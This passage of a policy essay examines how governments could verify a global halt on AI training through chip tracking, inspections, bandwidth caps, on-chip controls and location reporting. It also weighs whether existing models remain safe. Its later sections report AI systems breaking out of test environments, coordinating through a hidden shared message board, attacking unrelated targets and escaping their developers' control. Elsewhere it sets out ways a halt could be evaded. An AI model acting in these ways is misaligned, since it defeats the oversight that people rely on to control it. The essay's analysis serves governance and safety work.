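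Scher and colleagues also stress that their treaty would not nationalise chips. Owners could keep them, use them for permitted work and sometimes receive compensation or cheap electricity for moving them. If the American government needed to take chips, the constitution would require it to pay for them.

The most serious version of the liberty objection is that a state that knows where all the chips are, and can switch them off, could use that power against political opponents or companies it dislikes. Scher and colleagues concede that someone could abuse their system, but argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence might gain unrivalled power with almost no public oversight. That argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon. Anyone who doubts that it is coming would be accepting more state power to prevent a danger they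 don't expect. Safeguards such as independent courts, public records of shutdown orders and narrow legal powers would help either way, though authoritarian governments are unlikely to adopt them.

### Stopping production altogether

Some halt advocates would rather end the production of AI chips. They argue that governments can hide a data centre more easily than a chip factory, and that inspectors can check whether a factory has stopped production far more reliably than what millions of chips are doing. They would stop the sale of EUV machines and close the production lines for AI chips, but let factories keep making chips for phones and cars. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes stopping production as simple, since inspectors would only have to watch a few key suppliers.

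A ban on chip production would remove some of the worst problems with tracking. Smugglers would have no new chips to divert, and the world's stock would shrink as old chips failed. There would also be less spare hardware available when a halt ended.

But a ban on production would do nothing about the chips that already exist. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, and at the end of 2025 the world had enough chips for some 200 such clusters. To prevent a dangerous training run, governments would still need to find these chips and either monitor or destroy them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the existing chips and the factories, a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. That would give other countries plenty of time to respond, but people would lose existing AI services as well as future ones,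 and scientists would lose chips they use for weather and physics simulations.

Scher and colleagues therefore prefer monitoring chip production to banning it, and would ban it only if inspectors could not track new chips or prevent smuggling. Their provision for annual limits on production is a sensible compromise. Factories could replace chips as they wore out and add some for approved uses, but the amount of hardware that inspectors had to watch would not keep doubling. The limits would cost TSMC, Nvidia and their customers a lot of money, so governments would face heavy pressure to set them high.

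## Telling permitted use from forbidden training

Even if inspectors had found nearly all the world's AI chips and moved them into declared data centres, the countries in a treaty would still need a way to check how the chips were being used. A halt would let the data centres keep running existing models, which is a large part of what makes it tolerable. But the same chips can also train new models, and nobody outside the building can tell which they are doing.

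### What inspectors have to establish

The most detailed account of how they might do so comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who drew on existing research and 18 interviews with experts. In their framework, a government can prove that it has kept to an agreement if inspectors can confirm four claims:

1. It trained and ran its declared models in the way it says it did.
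2. Those models, and the data and code behind them, obey the rules.
3. The declared work accounts for everything its known data centres did.
4. It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

All four claims have to hold, because a government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check. Chip registration mainly addresses hidden data centres, while the other claims concern what happens inside declared ones.

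Baker and colleagues describe six ways to test the claims: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. If the six methods were independent and each had an even chance of catching a violation, together they would miss one in 64. Nobody has measured the real chances, and a government that controlled both the site and the staff might defeat several methods at once.

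These methods are meant for very large projects that run thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. Some forbidden training runs would therefore be too small for the methods to catch reliably, although security features in chips and devices on the network might work at a smaller scale. The methods suit a cap like Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP much better.

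The main options differ in what they show and in how many secrets they expose:

| Method | What it shows | What it exposes | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are present, connected and switched on | The site, plus company secrets if inspectors can read files | Possible now |
| Power sensors | Roughly how much computing the chips do | Little | Ordinary meters exist, but not a trusted system for this purpose |
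| Network taps | What data the chips exchange | Potentially weights and customers' data | Proposed |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether the owner described the work truthfully | Code, data and weights, unless a secure cluster does the rerun | Small research prototypes |
| Limits on links between chips | That large training runs would be very slow | Little | Proposed |
| Location reporting | Roughly where a chip is | Sites, and some operating data | In use |
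| On-chip licences and shut-off | That a chip has stayed within its permitted use | Little, if the design works | Proposed |

### Inspectors at the site

Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant mechanisms to put on the chips. Those mechanisms would later allow fewer inspections and a wider range of permitted work.

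Inspectors can confirm, in person or by camera, that the right number of chips is present, that nobody has moved or rewired them, and that machines meant to be off stay off. But they can't tell what a working chip is calculating without instruments or the owner's records.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. The companies already collect most of this, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of every experiment. Inspectors could have AI systems search the logs for suspicious activity, then question the staff concerned. The commentary calls this whole-lab inspection and offers it as a reply to people who think a slowdown must wait for years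 of research into monitoring technology.

Inspectors with access to a whole lab can judge what a piece of work is for, which no instrument can do. They could tell a customer's job from an experiment on a new training method, or compare a model before and after post-training to see whether it had become much more capable. A government that wanted to pace AI development rather than halt it could use the same access to let companies train models to be safer but not more capable.

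Letting inspectors read companies' code would expose an enormous amount of secret information. AI Frontiers replies that the secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research and both governments have capable spies and hackers. It also points out that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases. But counting warheads doesn't reveal how to build one, and the nuclear treaties let each side keep its warheads covered during inspections. Reading a company's code would reveal how it trains its models. Better training methods would then spread to both governments, making any chips that either had hidden more useful.

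Even so, whole-lab inspection is probably the only thorough method that two frightened governments could begin within weeks. Its main gap is that inspectors at the companies would not see a secret project elsewhere. AI Frontiers relies on chip tracking, satellite images and electricity records to rule out such a project.

Whistleblower programmes would be much cheaper and would reveal much less. Baker and colleagues consider them almost ready to use, but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A large company would find it hard to keep hundreds of engineers quiet, but a government with a small, carefully chosen team might be able to keep a violation secret.

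### Measuring the work and repeating some of it

In a more technical approach, inspectors estimate how much computation the chips did and check that it matches the total for the work the owner declared.

Power use is the obvious thing to measure, since a busy chip draws far more electricity than an idle one. Training also often has a recognisable pattern, because thousands of chips work and pause together, while the load from customers rises and falls through the day. But this pattern is only a clue, and inspectors would need to know how efficiently a particular job should run on a particular cluster to turn electricity use into a reliable count of operations. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved research problems.

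Inspectors can check whether the owner described the work truthfully by repeating some of it. If a company declares a permitted training run, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors pick a few intervals at random, train the model again from one copy to the next, and compare the results. They can check inference in the same way by rerunning a sample of past requests on the declared model. The results may not match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the inspectors need to know how much the results can differ when the declaration is true.

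Random checks can be cheap. If a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors repeat n randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they catch at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the work were false, 300 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching it. This assumes that they recognise a false piece when they repeat it. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop tests for records designed to pass inspection.

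The inspectors' computers would have to hold the company's model, code and data. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest small clusters that both governments would physically guard, so that each could trust the result without being able to take anything away. No such clusters exist yet.

Errors in measurement matter more at a large site. If inspectors could account for 99% of the computing at a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the remaining 1% would equal the computing of 1,000 H100s. Like a hidden cluster of that size, it could break MIRI's cap within two weeks but would need years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. So fairly crude accounting could prevent a run on the scale of today's largest, but enforcing MIRI's much lower cap would take far greater precision.

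Inspectors could check a cluster more closely with network taps, which copy the data passing between chips so that a secure computer can compare it with what the owner declared. Engineers could attach some taps to existing machines, but the strongest would need new hardware around the chips. Taps might expose model weights and private conversations, so both governments would have to examine the devices and agree on what they could report. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from this traffic that a cluster did only the declared work.

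Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But they expect that governments could probably circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip methods until engineers make substantial progress on these problems.

### Limiting the links between chips

Governments could also make large training runs impractical, so that inspectors would have less to detect. One way is to limit bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange each second.

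In a large training run, developers usually divide each batch of text among many groups of chips, each with a copy of the model. After each step, the groups combine their proposed adjustments to the weights so that the copies stay identical. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per adjustment, each group has to send about 200 gigabytes per step, and a long run might have 100,000 steps.

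A group of chips that only runs the model for customers sends and receives text. A server producing 10,000 tokens a second would send about 40 kilobytes a second.

If regulators limited the links between groups to one gigabit per second, sending 200 gigabytes would take about 27 minutes. A training run that sent this much at each of 100,000 steps would need five years for communication alone. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because their text would use less than a thousandth of the permitted bandwidth. Regulators could therefore prevent most large training runs without learning anything about the company's models or customers.

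*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of this idea in its plan for a "pause button". Each chip would belong to a fixed set and could exchange data at full speed only with other chips in that set. The sets would have to be big enough to run existing models, so Kimi K3 would need at least twenty H100s. Larger sets would be more useful to customers, but each could do more training by itself.

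The United States has already tried a much weaker limit on communication between chips. Its export rules of October 2022 covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 of these chips, called H800s, and its engineers designed their software around the slower links. In 2023 the United States dropped link speed from the rule. The limit was never meant to stop training altogether, and the H800's links were thousands of times faster than the gigabit in the example above. But the case shows that engineers adapt to a limit on communication if they have time and a strong enough reason.

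### How reinforcement learning blurs the line

Training differs from inference most clearly in pre-training, and much less clearly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own graded attempts at tasks.

When a model learns from its own attempts at a task, generating those attempts is inference, and it often takes most of the computing. A server does almost exactly the same work whether the model is writing a program for a customer or for its own training.

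Generating the attempts doesn't require fast links either. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Contributors' machines in different places produced the attempts, while a separate cluster adjusted the weights and periodically sent out a new version of the model.

A rule that reserved data centres for inference would therefore not be enough to prevent training. Inspectors could check periodically that a data centre was still running the approved weights, but they would also need to know what happened to the model's outputs. If millions of graded attempts went to another cluster instead of to customers, the data centre would be helping to train a model. Power meters and bandwidth limits are poor at detecting this, but inspectors who could read the company's records might find it quite easily.

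The amount of computing that a large reinforcement learning run needs still offers some protection, because the run involves a great many attempts and somebody has to account for the chips used to generate them. A cap should count this computing as well as the computing used to adjust the weights. Otherwise it would leave out the part of the process that uses the most computing.

### Controls inside the chips

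A hardware-enabled control is a mechanism in or attached to a chip that reports or limits where or how people use the chip. It could in principle be the most precise way to verify a halt, and it might also reveal the least information.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose several mechanisms besides fixed sets. A FLOP cap would stop a chip or cluster after a set amount of computing. Model locking would restrict how people could deploy a model. With offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, and its owner would need a new code each time the licence expired. The chip would not need an internet connection, and the authorities could shut it down by not renewing the licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that not all of these mechanisms are ready, especially those that require hardware changes.

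Many chips already have secure boot, which prevents them from starting up with software the manufacturer hasn't approved. Some also offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is working on it and can produce a signed statement about the software in use. Companies added these features to keep out hackers, but Baker and colleagues think more advanced versions could record what a chip has done and let a government prove that it followed the rules without showing anyone its models.

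Under a treaty, these features would have to withstand tampering by the chip's owner, which might be a government with the chip in its own laboratory. Governments would also have to trust the supplier. China would worry that an American company had built a backdoor into its chips, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei. Researchers have ideas for comparing a finished chip with its published design, but doing so is still an open problem.

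A 2024 report that Scher and colleagues cite estimates that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, so they would be ready between 2026 and 2029 if somebody does the work. Companies have since built much more modest mechanisms. daily.dev describes a tool that lets owners of Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips check cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether a chip is training a model. The lower end of the estimate now looks too optimistic.

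Chips already sold are a further problem. Baker and colleagues warn that governments may need to replace insecure ones, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The world's stock of chips has recently come close to doubling each year. If that continued and every new chip had the right features, the old chips would be only a quarter of the stock after two years. But they would still number in the tens of millions, far more than a secret project would need.

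A remote shut-off also concentrates power. Whoever held the codes could stop a rival's businesses and public services along with its training runs, and hackers would have a strong incentive to steal them. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. That would prevent one country from abusing the system, but it would also let one country block a justified shutdown.

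### Reporting where chips are

Location reporting has advanced further than any other hardware-enabled control, mainly because the United States wants to stop chip smuggling. Nvidia announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Software on the owner's server reports the chips' power use, temperature, performance and settings to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool also uses communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be.

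This works because nothing travels faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a computer in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply ten milliseconds later, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre, so it can't be in mainland China. The method can distinguish many countries, but it is too imprecise to identify a building.

The tool was optional for owners at first, so TechSpot thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The Commerce Department's export control office uses the records in its audits, and Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

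The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were powerful B300s, 100,000 chips would provide only about 1% of the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. But the tool costs nothing to use, and businesses may accept it if it helps them get export licences. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at one of Nvidia's partners, who called the new rules "another hurdle" but said his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval.

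Congress may soon require location checks. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. The main provision of that version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips in foreign countries, to show whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism need not be inside the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists site inspections, statements from the company and signals that measure delay as the possible methods.

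Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed adding the Act and other chip measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law, although neither chamber had voted on the combined package by early December. One of the other chip bills in the package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

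Chipmakers have disagreed about whether the requirement is practical. In March their trade association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet it. Nvidia did not confirm this. Its decision to impose location reporting on many of its customers makes the claim of infeasibility harder to believe, at least for newer chips.

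Rehman, who has no legal training, sees two other weaknesses in the bill. The committee's version refers to "periodic" inspections, though surprise inspections would be much more effective, and the year it allows is a long time in AI. The Commerce Department could fix both problems by inspecting unannounced and acting sooner.

Even a strict version would meet only part of what a halt needs. The Act covers chips in foreign countries, but American companies own most of the world's AI computing power and keep much of it in the United States, where China would want to verify it. The reports go to Nvidia and the US government, but China would want a neutral organisation to receive them. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, because customers can rent computing power from abroad. The Commerce Department tried to address such rentals in November by requiring licences to export advanced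 chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

### Training across scattered sites

Distributed training means training one model across chips at several sites. It is the main technical threat to verification, because better methods weaken limits on both bandwidth and cluster size.

Researchers at Google DeepMind published an influential method called DiLoCo in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The sites then share the changes to their weights, average them and start again from the combined result. In the main experiment, eight groups of chips produced a model as good as one from ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

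This makes a bandwidth limit much less effective. With gigabit links, communication alone would take five years for the 100-billion-weight model described earlier if the groups combined their adjustments after every step, but less than four days if they did so every 500 steps. To restore the five-year delay, regulators would have to lower the limit to about two megabits per second. A server could still send text to its customers at that speed, but sending pictures and video would be difficult. Newer methods also compress the adjustments before sending them, so the limit would have to be even lower.

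DiLoCo's first tests used very small models. In 2025 Google researchers found that a well-tuned version performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew, though the models they studied were still tiny by frontier standards. In April 2026 Google DeepMind described a successor, Decoupled DiLoCo, in which if one site fails or falls behind, the others can keep working. The company used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States.

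Other groups have trained larger models over the internet. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, released in late 2024, had 10 billion weights and learned from a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, one of the largest public runs of this kind, followed in early 2026. It had 72 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²³ FLOP

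That is about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the largest frontier runs have probably passed. It is also half of MIRI's cap and nearly fifty times the level at which its draft would require approval. So the known methods already work at a scale that a strict treaty would control, but developers have not used them over the ordinary internet for training runs close to the frontier. Leading companies do train models across several of their own data centres, connected by very fast private links, but those sites are enormous and inspectors would already be there.

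The most worrying possibility is that someone links many clusters that are each too small to register. About 200 clusters of sixteen H100s (3,200 chips, worth $100 million) could in theory reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. In practice they would probably need longer, since the original DiLoCo experiments showed diminishing returns beyond eight groups. A project with 200 sites would also involve many purchases and many people, any of whom might talk. This would be difficult but conceivable for a government, and better methods will make it easier.

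Barnett suggests several responses, beginning with a limit on the memory of unmonitored clusters. In a DiLoCo run, each site normally holds a complete copy of the model and the other numbers needed for training, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 45 terabytes. Developers could divide a bigger model among the sites, but the sites would then have to communicate much more often.

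A memory limit is attractive because memory is easy to count and does not depend on how the chips communicate. A limit of 320 gigabytes would restrict each site to training models of at most about 20 billion weights. But it would also stop small companies from running the largest open-weight models on unmonitored machines. And small models keep improving, as Gemma 2 9B showed, so the memory limit would have to fall over time, like the compute cap.

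Barnett's other suggestions are more intrusive. Governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but they would then have to track many more owners. They could ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfer patterns, although a competent adversary might evade detection, and the providers would learn a lot about innocent customers. Or they could leave the search to intelligence agencies, whose methods other countries can't easily check.

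The MIRI draft's ban on research into distributed training might slow further improvements, but DiLoCo and several of its successors are already public, and Barnett rates advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. Finding most of the chips is still the best protection for a halt meant to prevent runs larger than today's, because a scattered project needs at least as much computing as a centralised one, and usually more.

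### Switching the chips off

If governments did not trust any of these methods, they could still keep a halt in force by giving up more secrecy or more of the benefits of AI. Barnett suggests that they could demand to see everything the chips run. If that was unacceptable or unconvincing, they could switch the chips off or disconnect them, and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it.

As an intermediate step, AI Frontiers suggests converting particular data centres so that they can only do inference. Inspectors might, for instance, remove the fast cables between groups of servers and leave the ordinary internet connections. Anyone walking through the building could see that the cables were gone. Distributed training makes this less reassuring than it would have been a few years ago, but removing the cables would still rule out the fastest ways to train a large model.

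Governments could also let only as many chips run as they could inspect thoroughly. If inspectors could cover a tenth of the chips, hospitals and other important users could share that tenth while the rest stayed off. Somebody would have to decide which users were important, and the companies that owned the idle chips would lose a great deal of money.

Verifying that a data centre is completely off is easy by comparison. Its power use falls to almost nothing, and an inspector can seal the equipment without learning anything about the owner's models. But customers would lose the AI services they already had. Advocates of a halt usually promise that people could keep those services, and a halt that began by switching them off would lose many supporters. A threat to switch them off also becomes less believable as more people and businesses rely on AI. Barnett lists this dependence among the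 ways governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates it as hard to reverse.

Switching chips off does nothing about hidden ones. A government that left the treaty could also restart its data centres within days or weeks, so foreign inspectors would have to stay for as long as the halt lasted.

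## What models already in circulation could still become

Chip tracking and inspections are mostly ways to stop people from training new models. They would do little about an existing model that was already dangerous, or that someone could make dangerous with the few chips inspectors leave alone. Halt advocates therefore have to assume that existing models are safe enough to leave in circulation. They could make that assumption fairly comfortably in 2025, but by late 2026 it had become one of the weakest parts of their argument, mainly because AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones.

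### What counts as catastrophically dangerous

Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could substantially help build a harmful one, because AI research done through inference alone could undermine a compute cap. Barnett expects companies to be especially tempted to build such models, because automating research looks less dangerous than, say, designing a weapon.

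The definition doesn't settle how much help is too much. Barnett sometimes asks whether a model can "substantially aid" the development of a harmful successor, and sometimes whether it can automate enough research to lead to one. On a loose reading, the best coding models already meet the first test, since AI companies' own engineers use them all day. The second test is much stricter, because a model would have to carry research forward with little human help. People who disagree about whether existing models are safe to leave alone may be using different tests.

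### Getting more out of a trained model

Further training changes a model's weights, so a training cap applies to it. DeepSeek's R1 models, released in January 2025, show how much such training can improve a model. The company started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and, using only reinforcement learning, raised its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for V3. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that the extra training took several times the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow.

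That limit would still leave room for smaller improvements. 10²³ FLOP is enough to train a model the size of Kimi K2 on about 500 billion further tokens, a thirtieth of what Moonshot used in pre-training. That is a lot of data for improving a single skill. The economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), thinks that recent leaps in mathematics and hacking came mostly from longer post-training on older clusters.

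Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a training cap doesn't apply. When DeepSeek had the same R1 model answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, the score rose from 71% to 86.7%. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on pre-training compute would miss such gains. The EU's AI Act, for example, counts the compute used for training, and a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to include reasoning at inference.

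Longer reasoning takes much more computing, however. DeepSeek's extra 16 points took 64 times as much per question. Barnett points out that if a model became dangerous only after a huge amount of inference, running it might require a large cluster that inspectors were already watching. Training also still matters a great deal. Pachocki (2026) reports in *An Alien Mind* that better pre-training has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Those gains came after early 2025, when Caputo thought pre-training might be reaching its limits.

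Agent software, also called a scaffold or harness, is harder to regulate. It is an ordinary program that gives a model tools, instructions and a record of its work, then feeds it the results of each action. In 2025 researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI tested how much they could improve an agent by changing only this software. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, had a model repeatedly rewrite the program that ran it, and tested each new version. The agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. But the original program was very basic, and people had already written others about as good as the final version.

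Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a more worrying example in *Import AI 467*. Researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere combined open-weight models with a well-designed harness to make a prototype computer virus. The virus uses the models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers' GPUs to work out how to infect others.

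In 2026 the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that better agent software would keep creating new misuse risks for years, even if governments banned open models. The untapped potential of existing models is sometimes called a scaffold overhang. Kapoor is probably right about misuse, because a specialised program can turn a model's existing ability into a practical tool for crime. It is less clear that software can add much general ability. Nobody gets results like Claude Fable 5.2's by running GPT-4 inside a better program. The scaffold overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a policy meant to stop crime than to one meant to prevent superintelligence.

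MIRI's earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines a training run as a computation that optimises a model's parameters, and exempts prompting from its restrictions. Scher and colleagues go further in the notes to their later draft, where they write that the research ban would also have to cover inference algorithms. But thousands of ordinary businesses write agent software, and people need that software to get much use out of the AI the treaty would let them keep, so inspectors would struggle to tell which improvements were illegal.

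Many copies of one model can also divide up a job. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured progress as a share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

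The models in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident also worked as a group. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the hacking. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, with some agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. A training cap does not limit how many copies of a model people run, which is limited only by the supply of chips.

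### Models that do AI research

If an AI could design and train a better successor, and that successor could do the same, progress might continue with little human help. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as saying each version of Claude could then build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached this point, but it published a lot of evidence that Claude was speeding up the company's work.

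By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code isn't always better. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

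Anthropic also gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI system as much as possible without breaking the program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

This improvement doesn't mean that Claude could make a frontier training run 52 times cheaper. A program can run faster because it does fewer operations or because it makes better use of the chip. Only doing fewer operations would help a developer stay under a compute cap, because the cap counts operations. Better use of the chip would help someone with a hidden cluster finish sooner, but by at most a factor of 2.5 if developers already get around 40% of a chip's peak speed.

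Claude is much weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's suggestion was better. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, but it does suggest that Claude's judgement is improving.

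In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that might take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day they worked themselves. Before June, the agents had worked less in total than the staff. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

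Even modest help of this kind could shorten a halt. If a ban on research had slowed algorithmic progress to a 1.5-fold efficiency gain per year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would take more than eleven years to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²². If AI agents let the remaining secret researchers make progress three times as fast, the same drop would take less than four years.

The effect would probably be smaller. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as time to think of them, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important bottleneck as agents take over other work. A secret project would have far fewer chips than OpenAI. So limits on chips would still slow AI research even if AI systems did most of the thinking, although nobody knows by how much.

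### Whether existing models are still safe to leave alone

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs did not obviously seem capable enough that running them would substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. This was a reasonable judgement at the time, since three months earlier Anthropic's best model had achieved only a threefold improvement on the speed test. In 2026, Barnett still considered existing models safe to run.

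Amodei's September essay makes that position harder to defend. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation, and that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry. Pachocki expects progress to continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement. Neither gives a figure for how much AI has accelerated research overall. Both work for companies that benefit when investors believe in rapid progress, but they use these claims to argue for slowing down, which seems unlikely to attract investment.

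The published data supports a weaker claim than Amodei's. It shows that AI does a large and growing share of the work, while people still choose the direction and often have to step in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark saw a more than 60% chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Partial automation can still matter a great deal, since a company whose researchers work twice as fast may reach a dangerous model in half the time, even if the AI never chooses a research question.

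Leaving existing models alone looks hardest to justify for those that companies have developed but not released. OpenAI's unreleased prototype had already helped to break out of a test environment. Then, in August, the company found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety framework. OpenAI then restricted research on Astra to more secure environments. In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders says that Anthropic and Meta reviewed their own tests and found that their models had also escaped their control. Amodei describes the incidents at other companies as similar to OpenAI's but less severe.

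None of this proves that an internal model could cause a catastrophe. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his essay, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, so he evidently didn't think one could do so when he wrote it. But the internal models probably help substantially to develop their successors, and that is enough to make them catastrophically dangerous already on the loose version of Barnett's test. They may still be safe to keep on the strict version, but outsiders have too little information to rely on that.

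Customers can now use some models that are nearly as capable. A later version of Astra was on the public market by December, only months after OpenAI restricted its own researchers' access to the original. The best publicly available models can presumably do much of what OpenAI's research intern could do in September, but they still need direction. Their owners can watch how people use them, refuse requests and withdraw them altogether, which makes them easier to deal with in a halt than open-weight models of the same ability.

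Nobody seems to have measured how much the best open-weight models speed up AI research, but their lag in general capability gives a very rough idea. If they are between four and ten months behind the public frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about where the best public models were between February and August 2026. Anthropic's researchers were already reporting large gains from Mythos Preview in March, so someone who downloads K3.1 Pro today may get quite a lot of the same help. They would still need chips for their experiments and to know what to ask for.

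Open-weight models are probably still safe enough on the strict test, which matters most for whether a halt could work at all. They give a small team more help than it had in 2025, but there is no good evidence that they can carry AI research forward mostly by themselves. This might not stay true for long, because if developers keep training and releasing models, anyone will be able to download models as capable as today's best public ones sometime in 2027.

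### After someone trains a dangerous model

If a company trained a catastrophically dangerous model, realised this and wiped every disk, nobody could verify that the weights were gone. Barnett adds that even a tamper-proof log of what the company did with the weights would not prove it. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct data from physical signals that chips give off, and a company could do this much more easily with its own chips than an outsider could.

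Barnett thinks governments should respond to such a model by at least monitoring the developer's inference and watching for attempts to remove the weights. This might be too late, because someone could have copied the weights before the monitoring began. Governments would also have to keep watching for as long as the model remained dangerous, possibly forever.

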